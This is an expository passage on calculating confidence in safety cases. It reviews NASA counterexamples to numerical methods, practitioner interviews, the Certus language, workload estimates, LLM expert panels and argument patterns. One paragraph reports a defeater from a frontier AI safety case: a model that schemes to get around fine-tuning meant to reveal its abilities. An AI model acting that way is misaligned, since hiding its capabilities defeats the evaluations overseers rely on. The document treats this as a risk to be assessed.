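The formulas described so far can produce a confidence of 0.55 or 0.997 from the same three subclaims. An assessor needs some reason to think such a number is right before relying on it to approve a vehicle. In their 2016 NASA study, Graydon and Holloway looked for such a reason in every technique they could find, but mostly found none.

### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

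They collected twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related method, and one used weighted averages. For each technique they looked for evidence that its results are accurate, tried to reproduce the published example, and then altered the example to see whether the technique would give an absurd answer.

They reproduced at least part of the example for ten techniques, though this often took some investigation. One paper had a wrong parameter, which its authors acknowledged, and another had misprints in its equations. A third paper's method for putting the result into words was to take the middle of five grades, which would give "medium" whatever the evidence. Specialists made these mistakes in small examples of their own methods, so working engineers will probably make more in arguments with thousands of steps.

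Nine techniques gave implausible results on the altered examples, some for more than one reason. In six, good evidence for one claim hid missing or contrary evidence for another. Three gave different results depending on how analysts divided up the hazards, and three had faults specific to them. The remaining three of the twelve techniques were not tested this way because two had no example to reproduce and the third, Hobbs and Lloyd's, had an example too unclear for anyone to build a fair variant of it.

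A single counterexample proves that a technique sometimes gives an unacceptable answer, so the technique's output alone isn't enough to justify approving a system. The counterexample doesn't show how often this happens, that the underlying probability theory is wrong, or that experts do better without the technique. A technique with known failures could still be right in most real cases, but a worked example with a sensible answer can't establish that, and most of the papers offered no other evidence. Graydon and Holloway reused the original weights, rules and figures where they could, to keep defenders from blaming the inputs.

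Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques they examined for calculating confidence need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. A journal version of their work appeared in *Safety Science* in 2017.

### One bad hazard among twenty-one

The first counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. The technique rates the sufficiency of the evidence for a claim from 0 to 1. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each of its hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21 hazards and then spoiled the evidence that one of them had been dealt with.

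| Situation | Sufficiency of the safety claim |
|---|---|
| All 21 hazards have reasonable evidence | 0.801 |
| Somebody set up the proof for one hazard wrongly, so it shows nothing | 0.765 |
| Instead, service records show one hazard occurring far too often | 0.777 |

Ayoub and colleagues judge an argument by comparing its sufficiency with its uncertainty. The uncertainty is about 0.1 in all three rows, so their technique would accept all three. This is because each hazard, weighted equally, contributes one twenty-first of the total, and even completely disproving one can lower the result by only about 0.04.

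Multiplying avoids this problem but creates the opposite one. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski's technique multiplies beliefs when a claim needs every subclaim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with twenty hazards, with certainty about four, "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The result was "very low" confidence in safety, the same as for a system with almost no evidence about one hazard and certainty about the rest. Any threshold that rejected the second system would also reject the first, whose safety case is about as good as real ones get.

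Bloomfield and Rushby accept that one weak subclaim among many hardly changes the result of their averaging formula. They argue that a hazard with a worthless proof would fail the soundness check before anyone calculated confidence.

This works for the extreme cases in the table, but less well when a subclaim is only doubtful. Suppose a goal needs twenty subclaims, with 99% confidence in nineteen and 70% in the last. An assessor who accepts the last one as true gets an average of 97.6%, although the chance that all twenty are true is at most 70%, while an assessor who rejects it gets no number. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the yes-or-no judgement rather than the calculation.

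Bloomfield and Rushby want to use the numbers to find weak subclaims like this one, but an assessor can't infer its 70% from the 97.6% at the top. Their other suggestion, to keep the older product and sum-of-doubts formulas as warning signals, is more useful here. Summing the doubts in this example gives 51%, which would prompt most assessors to look for the cause.

### Dividing one hazard into several

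The number of hazards a system has depends partly on how analysts divide them. "Pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle" could count as one hazard, or as three if the analysts list cars, vans and buses separately.

Graydon and Holloway show the effect most clearly with Yamamoto's weighted-average technique, which scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). Their invented system has ten hazards. Nine score 2, and the tenth scores −1 because the only evidence is an engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control. The ten scores average 1.7. Averaging that with a score of 2 for the completeness of the hazard list gives 1.85 for safety, or "strongly satisfied" after rounding. If the analysts describe the first nine hazards as a single hazard, with no change to the system or the evidence, the same calculation gives 1.25, or "satisfied".

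A second example, using Ayoub's technique, appears to contain an error. Merging 19 of the 21 hazards supposedly cuts sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.079 and makes an acceptable argument unacceptable. But dividing the total by 21 gives 0.079, and only three hazards remain after the merge. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of about 0.07, so the technique would probably still accept the argument. The fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still large enough to support the objection.

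Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with percentages. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replace the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, and the average becomes

$$\frac{10\times95\%+50\%}{11}=90.9\%.$$

They call this contrived because they think an argument of this kind divides naturally, so the choice of subclaims is unlikely to be arbitrary. They add that if someone split one test campaign into ten, each small campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole, and the average would not change wildly.

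The point about testing holds for evidence but not for claims. If engineers are 95% confident that they have controlled a hazard in all ten of its forms, they must be at least 95% confident about each form, because each of the ten claims is weaker than the combined claim. If the ten are independent and equally likely to be true, confidence in each should be about 99.5%. The overall average then rises to 95%, so splitting the claim makes the distortion worse even when it is done honestly.

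Bloomfield and Rushby's own weighted formula already provided a better answer. If the ten small subclaims share the original subclaim's half of the weight, the result stays at 72.5%, as it would with any number of subclaims. The weights must then be based on something other than the number of subclaims, such as each hazard's share of the total risk, which somebody has to estimate. In every example Graydon and Holloway found of a weighted argument over hazards, the weights were equal.

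### A hazard list that nobody believes

In the third counterexample, confidence that the hazard analysis is complete has almost no effect on the calculated confidence in safety, though it should matter a great deal. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng proposed a standard Bayesian network in 2012 and applied it to an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the hazard analysis was complete, the network gave 89.46% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% to 99.9% and got 89.996%, then lowered it to 0.1% and got 86.404%.

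It is hard to imagine an assessor who is almost sure that the hazard list is incomplete and also 86% sure that the system is safe. The reason for the result becomes clear if one writes the calculation as

$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.9\,c + s\,(1-c),$$

where $c$ is confidence that the list is complete, 0.9 is confidence in safety if it is, and $s$ is the chance that the system is safe if the list is incomplete. All three published results fit $s=0.864$. In other words, the network treats an incomplete hazard list as nearly harmless. Its proposers called the table responsible "very arbitrary" and said that experts and stakeholders should discuss it in practice. The fault therefore lies in one input, and Bayes' theorem is not to blame.

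Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, which amounts to setting $s$ to zero. They would also reject the pessimistic version as unsound before calculating. They give its confidence in the hazard list as 0.01%, but the NASA study used 0.1%. Hafver and colleagues mention a third rule, which sets $s$ to 0.5 to represent complete ignorance, but advise against it because it suggests too much precision.

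| Confidence that the list is complete | 2012 network ($s=0.864$) | Ignorance rule ($s=0.5$) | Multiplication ($s=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% | 0.09% |

Multiplication resolves the counterexample, since low confidence in the hazard list now gives a low result. But the product is again only a lower limit, because some missing hazards are trivial and the design may happen to control others. A result of 0.09% therefore does not mean that the system is almost certainly unsafe.

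The middle row matters more in practice, because real assessors are more likely to be 85% sure of a hazard list than 0.1% sure. In that row the three rules differ by up to 13 percentage points, and all three answers look reasonable. To learn which is closest, somebody would have to find out how often systems with incomplete hazard lists turn out to be unsafe, since testing extreme cases can't settle it.

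### What the replies leave open

Bloomfield and Rushby have good answers to much of the NASA critique, and their soundness check improves on techniques that average good evidence with bad. But these answers show only that the method avoids certain absurd results, which is much weaker than showing that it is accurate. They support the method with derivations and worked examples, the kinds of support that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient in the older papers.

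The older techniques have two other gaps, both hard for any method to fill. First, no trustworthy source gives figures for how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, so the inputs are mostly expert opinion. Second, few of the papers explain precisely how the result should lead to a decision. If a calculation ends at 80%, the reader can't tell whether that is far too low, barely enough or ample. This also makes it hard to test whether the technique works.

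The replies also depend heavily on the judgement of soundness, and whether stricter logic leads to better decisions is an open question. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubted that formalising safety arguments improves them or is worth the effort, and warned that it could reduce the number of people able to take part. A mechanical engineer who can spot a missing hazard in a plain English argument might be unable to follow the same argument in logical symbols. Bloomfield and Rushby keep their claims in ordinary language, which reduces this risk, but people still have to decide whether each claim is true.

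### The student experiment

Only two of the twelve techniques came with an empirical test, and Cyra and Górski's was the more informative. They recruited 31 final-year Master's students in information technology, gave them a two-hour lecture on this type of argument, and split them into three groups, one for each of three kinds of argument step. Each student received five short arguments with the strength of the premises already filled in and judged how strongly each conclusion followed, using a four-level verbal scale for the decision (from "rejectable" to "acceptable") and a six-level one for confidence in it.

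Cyra and Górski calculated two measures, both as root-mean-square differences, which give large disagreements extra weight. Graydon and Holloway report the range of results across types of argument step.

| Comparison | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| A student's first answer and the same student's repeated answer | 0.62 of a level | 1.03 levels |
| A student's answer and the technique's answer | 0.66 of a level | 1.10 levels |

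The technique agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with themselves, which is close to the best any formula could do. The differences were smallest on the four-level scale and largest on the six-level one, and each of the four figures is a little over a fifth of its scale's full length.

Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but find two main weaknesses. Cyra and Górski tested the technique on the same student answers they had used to set its scaling functions. A formula will naturally fit the answers it was tuned to, and the papers don't mention any check on fresh data. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, with about ten students per group and five simple arguments each. Experienced assessors might reason differently about a real safety case.

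Cyra and Górski called the second measure "accuracy", but it compares the technique with human opinion. If people generally overrate a certain kind of argument, a technique that matches their opinions perfectly will overrate it too.

### The expert survey

The other test was a survey by Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara, whose technique turns checklist answers into confidence in an item of evidence. They showed a presentation to 21 safety experts, some picked personally and others recruited through LinkedIn, and asked whether the approach would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

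Nobody in this survey assessed any evidence, so the survey measures whether the idea sounded promising. Graydon and Holloway point out that people answering such questions tend to give the response they think the researchers want, and that the papers describe no precautions against this. There is also no reason to think that experts can tell how accurate a technique is by watching a presentation about it.

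Graydon and Holloway's counterexample to the same technique shows how easily a presentation could miss a serious fault. The checklist for a hazard log covers whether a different person verified it, whether records name the manager responsible, whether there are attendance records, and whether information exists about the staff's competence. If two engineers with a long record of incompetence work independently and attend all the right workshops, the answer to every question is "absolutely", since a record of incompetence is information about competence. The technique then produces very high confidence in their hazard log. Rewording the fourth question would fix this case, but only after somebody notices the problem.

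### Has unaided judgement done any better?

An assessor who rejects calculation still has to decide whether to believe the safety case, and there is little evidence that unaided judgement has passed a harder test than calculation has. The student experiment is as much evidence about people as about the formula. It found that when the same person rated the same argument twice, the rating could shift by a fifth of the scale.

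Studies of expert judgement outside safety cases are not reassuring either. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) concluded that experts' estimates of risk have no superior accuracy and that methods for combining several experts' estimates don't make them more valid. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert forecasts with outcomes and found that the errors had very fat tails, meaning that a few forecasts were wrong by enormous factors. Averaging does little to correct such errors. If nine experts put a failure rate at one in a million and a tenth puts it at one in a hundred, the average is about one in a thousand, almost entirely because of the tenth expert. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) used simulated data to show that such averages may never converge, however many forecasts are added.

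These findings count against both numerical methods and qualitative review. Numerical methods use expert estimates as inputs, and a reviewer who writes "the evidence is adequate" relies on a similar estimate without stating it. The findings only partly apply to safety arguments, however, because forecasting how often a valve will fail is a different task from judging whether an argument has a gap, and experts may be better at the second. Fat tails are a bigger problem for the failure rates stated in claims than for confidence in the claims, because confidence is a probability and can't exceed 1.

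*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Ayoub and colleagues thought that asking assessors to rate both the sufficiency and the insufficiency of evidence would help, but reported only preliminary experience. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes writing a safety case as subjective and manual review as slow and dependent on considerable expertise, and proposes using language models to help review GSN arguments. Automation might make reviews faster and more consistent, but a language model's judgments would need checking against outcomes just as much as a person's.

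Graydon and Holloway nevertheless put the burden of proof on those who propose numerical methods. They argue that if a numerical method and a verbal one are equally unproven, the numerical one may be more dangerous because readers will trust it more. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving two groups of assessors the same flawed safety case, with a calculated confidence of 96% included for only one group. They could then compare how many assessors in each group find the flaw.

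### How to test a confidence figure

Graydon and Holloway suggest three lines of research. The first is to test repeatability, meaning whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results. Repeatability is necessary but far from sufficient, since a technique that always gave a rating of "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. The second is to ask several teams to write safety arguments for the same system and check that the technique rates all the acceptable ones alike. An equally weighted average would probably do badly on this test, because teams would divide the hazards differently.

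The most important test of calculated confidence, and the hardest, is whether it predicts what happens in service. The test is hard because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Regulators also keep systems that inspire little confidence off the road, so the record would mostly contain systems that somebody already believed were safe. To check whether top claims given 99% confidence are true at least 99% of the time, researchers would have to follow about 300 approved systems without finding an unsafe one.

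Subclaims are more practical to test first, because each safety case has many of them and service data can show within months that some are false. Suppose assessors give 95% confidence to each of 200 subclaims, such as "fewer than 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen after dark". If the assessors are well calibrated and the subclaims are independent, about ten should be false, give or take three. Twenty false subclaims would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The same test would work for assessors who use no formula, if they wrote down a probability for each subclaim before the vehicles went into service.

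## What practitioners use and what the methods cost

Researchers developed most of the methods for calculating confidence, and practitioners who write safety cases seem to rarely use them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of these practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

### Nineteen interviews

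The researchers emailed 29 people, mostly from their own professional networks, and 25 replied. Four of those did not meet the entry criteria, which included having worked on a safety case for a real system, and two more dropped out before their interviews. The remaining 19 averaged 16 years' experience in systems assurance. Nine had worked on safety cases for cars, six on defence systems, and three or four each on aircraft, railways, mines or oil and gas, nuclear plants and medical systems. Many had worked in several industries. Thirteen were in North America, four in Britain and two elsewhere in Europe.

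All of them relied on review, and many combined it with other methods.

| Method | Participants who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent experts | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, from standards such as UL 4600 or from the company itself | 9 |
| Questioning each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| A numerical method on a real system | 2 |

The interviewer asked everyone about numerical methods but left people to bring up other methods themselves, so some of the counts for those other methods may be too low.

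Participants valued review mainly for the discussion between reviewers and authors, although one thought the industry relied on it too heavily. One participant's company had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it first tried listing defeaters, or doubts about the case. It found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. But participants complained that they never know when to stop looking for defeaters.

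### Why they distrust the numbers

Of the nineteen participants, thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and five had no opinion or gave unclear answers. The critics doubted that the methods work, and some thought a baseless number was worse than none because colleagues would trust it. Others thought that a single figure loses too much of an argument's detail, or that experts who understand a process well may still be unable to express their knowledge as a number. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove that figure.

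Some of these objections also apply to words. Reviewers can disagree about whether evidence is "adequate" as easily as about whether it deserves 80% or 90%. But when they disagree in words, they usually have to explain why, whereas they can enter both numbers into a calculation without discussing the difference.

Eleven of the thirteen critics knew about numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two people who had, one's opinion was unclear. The other, who had used a Bayesian network, was positive and found that experts gave more useful judgements when they could react to a starting estimate, even an arbitrary one. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these practitioners are reluctant to use the methods, but weak evidence of how well the methods perform.

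Sixteen participants thought assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended. The obstacles participants mentioned most often were the extra work (13 people), poor guidance (12) and results that are hard to interpret (10).

Diemert and colleagues used a convenience sample (people they could easily reach), so the shares may not hold for the profession as a whole. No list of safety-case practitioners exists from which to draw a random sample. Diemert has published on defeaters and works for a company that develops safety-case software, so his contacts may use defeaters more than most practitioners do. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, 13 critics out of 19 would be consistent with anywhere from about 45% to 85% of all practitioners being critics.

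### Certus: named levels and written rules

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) try to answer several of these objections with a small programming language. An assessor writes "Sn1 is high" instead of choosing a probability, and writes a rule for each step of the argument instead of choosing weights.

Each named level stands for a fuzzy set, which is a range with blurred edges. In their example, confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 is fully "high", while confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.8 to 0.9 is only partly so. To rank two levels, Certus reduces each set $A$ to a single number. It takes the midpoint $M$ of the range that remains at each degree of membership $\alpha$, and averages the midpoints:

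$$F(A)=\int_0^1 M(A_\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

If the edges of "high" slope evenly, the range narrows from 0.5–0.9 to 0.6–0.8 as $\alpha$ rises. The midpoint is always 0.7, so $F=0.7$.

The following rules for the pedestrian example are invented. They treat assumption A1, that the test data represent the operating domain, as a supporting claim, so an assessor can give it a level too.

```
G2 is Sn1

G3 is cases
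  Sn2 > med -> med,
  otherwise Sn2

G1 is cases
  G3 >= med -> min(G2, A1),
  otherwise min(G2, G3, A1)
```

Certus applies the first line that matches. The rule for G3 limits the simulation tests to medium confidence because nobody has compared the simulator's images with those from a real camera. Diemert and Weber use a similar limit in a cruise-control example, where inspecting the source code can never give more than high confidence that the software behaves correctly. The rule for G1 requires only medium confidence in the simulations. If they reach it, confidence in G1 is the lower of the levels for the road tests and A1.

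An author who doesn't want to write a rule can use a ready-made one called FUSE. It scores the levels from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the scores and rounds down. The two approaches can give quite different results.

| Situation | G2 | G3 | A1 | G1 with the written rules | G1 with FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is good | Very high | Medium | High | High | High |
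| The recordings contain no winter driving | Very high | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| The detector does badly in simulation | Very high | Very low | High | Very low | Medium |

FUSE hides one bad step among good ones, as the averages in the NASA counterexamples do. The written rules avoid this only because their author chose to take the minimum. Certus lets reviewers see that choice. An engineer who knows nothing about probability theory can read the rule that simulation counts for at most medium confidence and object to it.

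FUSE also seems to handle defeaters badly, because it gives them negative scores and includes them in the average. Suppose G2 has a test report at "very high" (5) and one defeater that investigators have reduced to "zero" (0). The average is 2.5, which rounds down to "low", so a doubt that nobody believes any longer would still lower the result by three levels. Certus checks every rule against 12 requirements for defeaters before calculating, and this check should reject such a result. Diemert's thesis has separate versions of the ready-made rules for different views of how a defeater affects belief.

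Named levels are still subjective, since two assessors can disagree about whether a test report deserves "high" or "very high". In 2025, Diemert and Weber wrote that studies were still needed to show that practitioners can use Certus and that its results are trustworthy.

### How long a calculation takes

Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate the extra work by counting the decisions an assessor must make. Their typical argument, whose size is based on six published ones, has about 225 claims and defeaters whose support the assessor must combine ($C$) and about 132 items of evidence or residual doubts to judge ($E$), or 357 nodes in total.

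They assume that software defaults are good enough for four-fifths of the combining steps, leaving one decision for each. The other fifth need $p$ decisions each, and every item of evidence needs $v$. The average case is therefore

$$\text{decisions}=C\,(0.2p+0.8)+vE.$$

For the Bayesian-network method of Hobbs and Lloyd, $p$ is about 3.7 and $v$ is 1, which gives $225\times1.54+132\approx480$. The comparison uses the Dempster–Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, in which experts give both a decision and their confidence in it.

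| Method | $p$ | $v$ | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Decisions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 3.7 | 1 | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 6.4 | 2 | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |
| Certus | 1.7 | 1 | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |

The worst case for Certus is so large because an author could write a separate line for every combination of subgoal levels, though nobody would sensibly do so. The 2026 version has nine levels, from "reject" (surely false) through "uncertain" to "certain", so a goal with two subgoals would need 81 lines.

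The estimated hours are much less certain than the decision counts. Diemert and Weber relied on intuition when they assumed five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about combining claims. They describe the results as rough illustrations.

Small changes to these assumptions alter the comparison. Judging evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus, and the Bayesian-network method needs only about 45 minutes more in total, so the model gives little reason to prefer either. The Dempster–Shafer method looks slow mainly because the model assumes an expert needs five minutes to decide about each item and another five to give their confidence in that decision. If an expert could read a report once and give both answers in five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to 15. The model also assumes only 30 seconds for deciding how strongly one claim depends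 on another, which is very little. If each of those decisions took five minutes, the totals would be about 40 hours for the Bayesian network, 61 for Dempster–Shafer and 33 for Certus.

The assumptions also favor Certus, which Diemert and Weber invented. The model counts one decision per subclaim for a custom rule, so the three-input rule for G1 above would take 90 seconds. But whoever writes that rule has to choose a threshold, two outcomes and the order of the lines, and then check that they make sense together.

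Even the longest of these estimates is less than two working weeks for one assessor, which is probably acceptable for a driverless vehicle. But the model excludes training, writing a justification for each input, settling disagreements between assessors, and repeating the work when the software changes. Those tasks could easily take longer than choosing the numbers.

### Asking language models for the numbers

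Someone still has to supply the inputs to these methods. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues try to get them from a panel of language models because they had no access to human experts. They prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, to play 40 expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. It stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed least between rounds.

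Barrett and colleagues asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters was to be true. The defeaters concerned an argument that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. The answers for seven of them were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities, was put at 19%. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the results typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

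This consistency does not make the estimates accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge, and a panellist gets more weight for not changing its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers also tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and it was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. But it avoided extreme probabilities. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every event the average rate at which such events happen, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. The seven estimates have much the same weakness. They are within 11 points of each other, so they give a developer little help in deciding which defeater to investigate first.

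The panel did not produce the figures of 48%, 81% and 56% for the three stages of taking a dangerous AI system offline within a week. Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs to illustrate the calculation. For each stage, they multiplied confidence in the claim given the evidence by confidence in the conditions that make the evidence relevant:

$$0.6\times0.8=0.48,\qquad 0.9\times0.9=0.81,\qquad 0.8\times0.7=0.56.$$

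As before, the product of the confidences is 21.8%, and the sum-of-doubts method gives zero because the doubts add up to 115%. Adding a further assumption that no delays occur between the stages, with 80% confidence, reduces the product to about 17%.

Either method would need all seven inputs to be about 99.3% to reach 95%. One of them concerns whether executives would shut down a commercial product when their own emergency protocol requires it, and it's hard to see what evidence could justify 99.3% confidence that they would.

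### When numbers help a decision

A calculation can help compare options even when nobody should believe its total. Barrett and colleagues compare the effects of refuting two defeaters in the shutdown example. Answering the doubt that attacks may go undetected for weeks would raise one input from 0.6 to 0.85 and the total from 17% to 25%. Answering the doubt that managers under pressure will ignore the protocol would raise another input from 0.8 to 0.9 and the total only to 20%.

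Under the product rule, the first change multiplies the total by 1.42 and the second by 1.13, whatever the other inputs are. The ranking can therefore be right even if the 17% is meaningless, though it still depends on the guesses of 0.85 and 0.9. Comparisons between two designs have a similar advantage, because much of the error may cancel if the same assessors judge both and are too optimistic about simulation evidence in each.

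The priority score that Barrett and colleagues build from these figures is less convincing. It sums the probability that a defeater is true and the effect of refuting it, then divides by the effort of investigating it. A defeater that is probably true but has no effect on the top claim can get a high score. Multiplying the probability by the effect would avoid this.

Numbers or ordered levels can also show where more work would be wasted. In the pedestrian example without winter recordings, raising confidence in G2 from "very high" to "certain" leaves G1 at "low", while raising confidence in A1 from "low" to "high" brings G1 to "high". The developers should therefore record winter drives before running more summer tests.

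Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers can also use a confidence figure to justify weaker evidence for the less risky parts of a system. The international standard for programmable electronic safety systems and the car industry's version of it each have four integrity levels. The figure matters less for the most critical parts, because developers should do as much as they can for those anyway.

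### When words and numbers mislead

Confusion over the phrase "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion contributed to a major strategic failure, an example that Bloomfield and Rushby take from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The same problem arises in a safety case if engineers write that they have "reasonable confidence" in a detector and mean 60%, but the regulator understands 95%. Attaching a range to each word, as Certus does, would at least reveal the disagreement.

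In the *Challenger* case, the engineers expressed their worry about the seals in words, while the managers gave numerical estimates. Managers reviewing the pedestrian detector could similarly see a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 alongside an engineer's note that nobody has tested the vehicle in snow. The precise figure may well get more attention, although it doesn't measure how well the detector works in snow.

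People can also misread a correct number. Diemert and Weber give the example of someone who hears "0.93 confidence" and concludes that the system has a 7% chance of failing. The 7% is doubt about a claim, and the claim might be false in a way that rarely causes harm. Wording can also affect decisions. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which patients were more likely to accept a drug when told it had a 90% chance of causing no side effects than when told it had a 10% chance of causing them. They recommend showing executives the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the extent of expert agreement alongside any confidence figure.

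A useful summary for the pedestrian detector might be "We have high confidence (60–80%) that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 from April to October. We have no winter tests." A manager who read only the percentage could still approve the vehicle for January, so the operating restriction should appear in the claim itself.

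## Argument patterns and the diversity of topics in a safety case

An assurance case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents, according to research cited in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, 2024). Authors can save some of this work with an argument pattern, which is a reusable argument structure with blanks to fill in for a particular system. A pattern saves more work when it suits more systems, or more parts of one system. Reuse is harder for driverless vehicles because the argument has to cover subjects as different as image recognition, brakes and the people who supervise the vehicle remotely.

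### What a pattern fixes and leaves open

In the 1990s, Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Patterns* that engineers already reused arguments by copying text from one safety case into the next. A copied argument might depend on an assumption that was false for the new system. If someone later found a fault in the original, the copies were also hard to find.

Kelly and McDermid took the idea of a pattern from software design, which had borrowed it from the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander tried to write down what makes buildings pleasant to use, such as a second exit from a courtyard so that people walk through it. A safety case pattern similarly records an argument that has worked before. It consists of a GSN diagram with blanks and a written description of its purpose, the situations it suits and the common mistakes. Kelly and McDermid consider the description essential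 because an author who has only the diagram may use it where it doesn't apply.

GSN has extra symbols for patterns.

| Feature | Symbol | What the author does |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Words in curly brackets, with a small triangle below the element | Replaces the words with details of the system |
| Blank that also needs support | Small diamond with a horizontal line through it | Fills in the blank, then develops the argument below it |
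| Repetition | Solid ball on an arrow | Repeats the element, for example once for each hazard |
| Option | Hollow ball on an arrow | Includes the element or leaves it out |
| Choice | Solid diamond where an arrow branches | Picks a stated number of branches, such as at least one of two |

In Kelly and McDermid's pattern for arguing over a system's functions, the top goal is "{System X} is safe". The safety case writer repeats the goal "{Function Y} is safe" for each safety-related function, then claims either that the functions do not interact or that their interactions are not hazardous. The pattern requires this structure, but the writer must still identify the functions, determine which claim about interactions is true, and provide evidence for the claims.

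### From a software catalogue to a formal definition

Kelly's first catalogue offered patterns for unconnected parts of an argument. Weaver's 2003 catalogue connected the parts, but Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, found its structure too rigid for new technologies. Their five patterns follow software through "tiers" of development, such as requirements, architecture, detailed design and code. At each tier, the safety case author argues that the design preserves the safety requirements from the tier above, that it adds no hazardous errors, and that the software meets each requirement.

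For each requirement, the author of a safety case can cite evidence at the current tier, pass the requirement down to the next tier, or do both. With ten requirements, these three options allow $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations at a single tier. All of them follow the pattern, but some would make much weaker arguments. Hawkins and Kelly therefore suggest that authors may need a separate argument to justify their choices. They leave detailed guidance on showing that evidence satisfies a requirement to future work, so the catalogue is least specific about how evidence supports the argument.

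Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, define patterns mathematically so that software can fill them in. A pattern is a set of six items,

$$P=\langle N,\,l,\,p,\,m,\,c,\,\rightarrow\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the set of elements in the diagram and $l$ records each element's type, text and status. The name and type of each blank are in $p$, the permitted numbers of repetitions and choices are in $m$ and $c$, and the arrow stands for the links. An author or a program turns the pattern into a finished argument with four operations:

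- replace a blank with a value of the right type
- select branches at a choice
- make copies of a repeated branch
- unroll a loop, which lets a requirement lead to smaller requirements of the same form

$P\sqsubseteq A$ means that these operations can turn pattern $P$ into the finished argument $A$. The meaning of the pattern is the set of all such arguments, $\{A : P\sqsubseteq A\}$. Denney and Pai also rule out loops that cannot end.

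An argument can follow a pattern under this definition and still be weak. Denney and Pai's program, AdvoCATE, fills in patterns from a table of hazards or requirements and produces a correctly formed argument, but any hazard missing from the table will also be missing from the argument. The repetition symbol also permits zero copies, so an argument could follow a pattern without covering any hazards. Kelly and McDermid's pattern for reducing risk guards against this in one branch, where an author who claims that there are no intolerable risks has to cite the hazard log as evidence.

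Denney and Pai suggest that a pattern could also state how much support its inference gives, but they leave this to future work and expect it to need a more fundamental approach.

### Patterns for machine learning and driverless vehicles

The AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides argument patterns for the stages of developing a learned component. Odu adapted the patterns for the scoping, safety requirements and deployment stages to the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts the paths of other road users.

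*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* covers more of the vehicle. Its templates include requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and sensors that use machine learning, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Lee, Zhu and colleagues use "template" for the blueprint of a safety case and "pattern" for a reusable fragment.

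Lee and colleagues' own scheme classifies the parts of an argument rather than its subjects, with three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. A comparative argument, for example, is meant to show that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which helps when testers have no agreed set of correct answers. Lee and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it provides little evidence about whether the scheme suits a vehicle.

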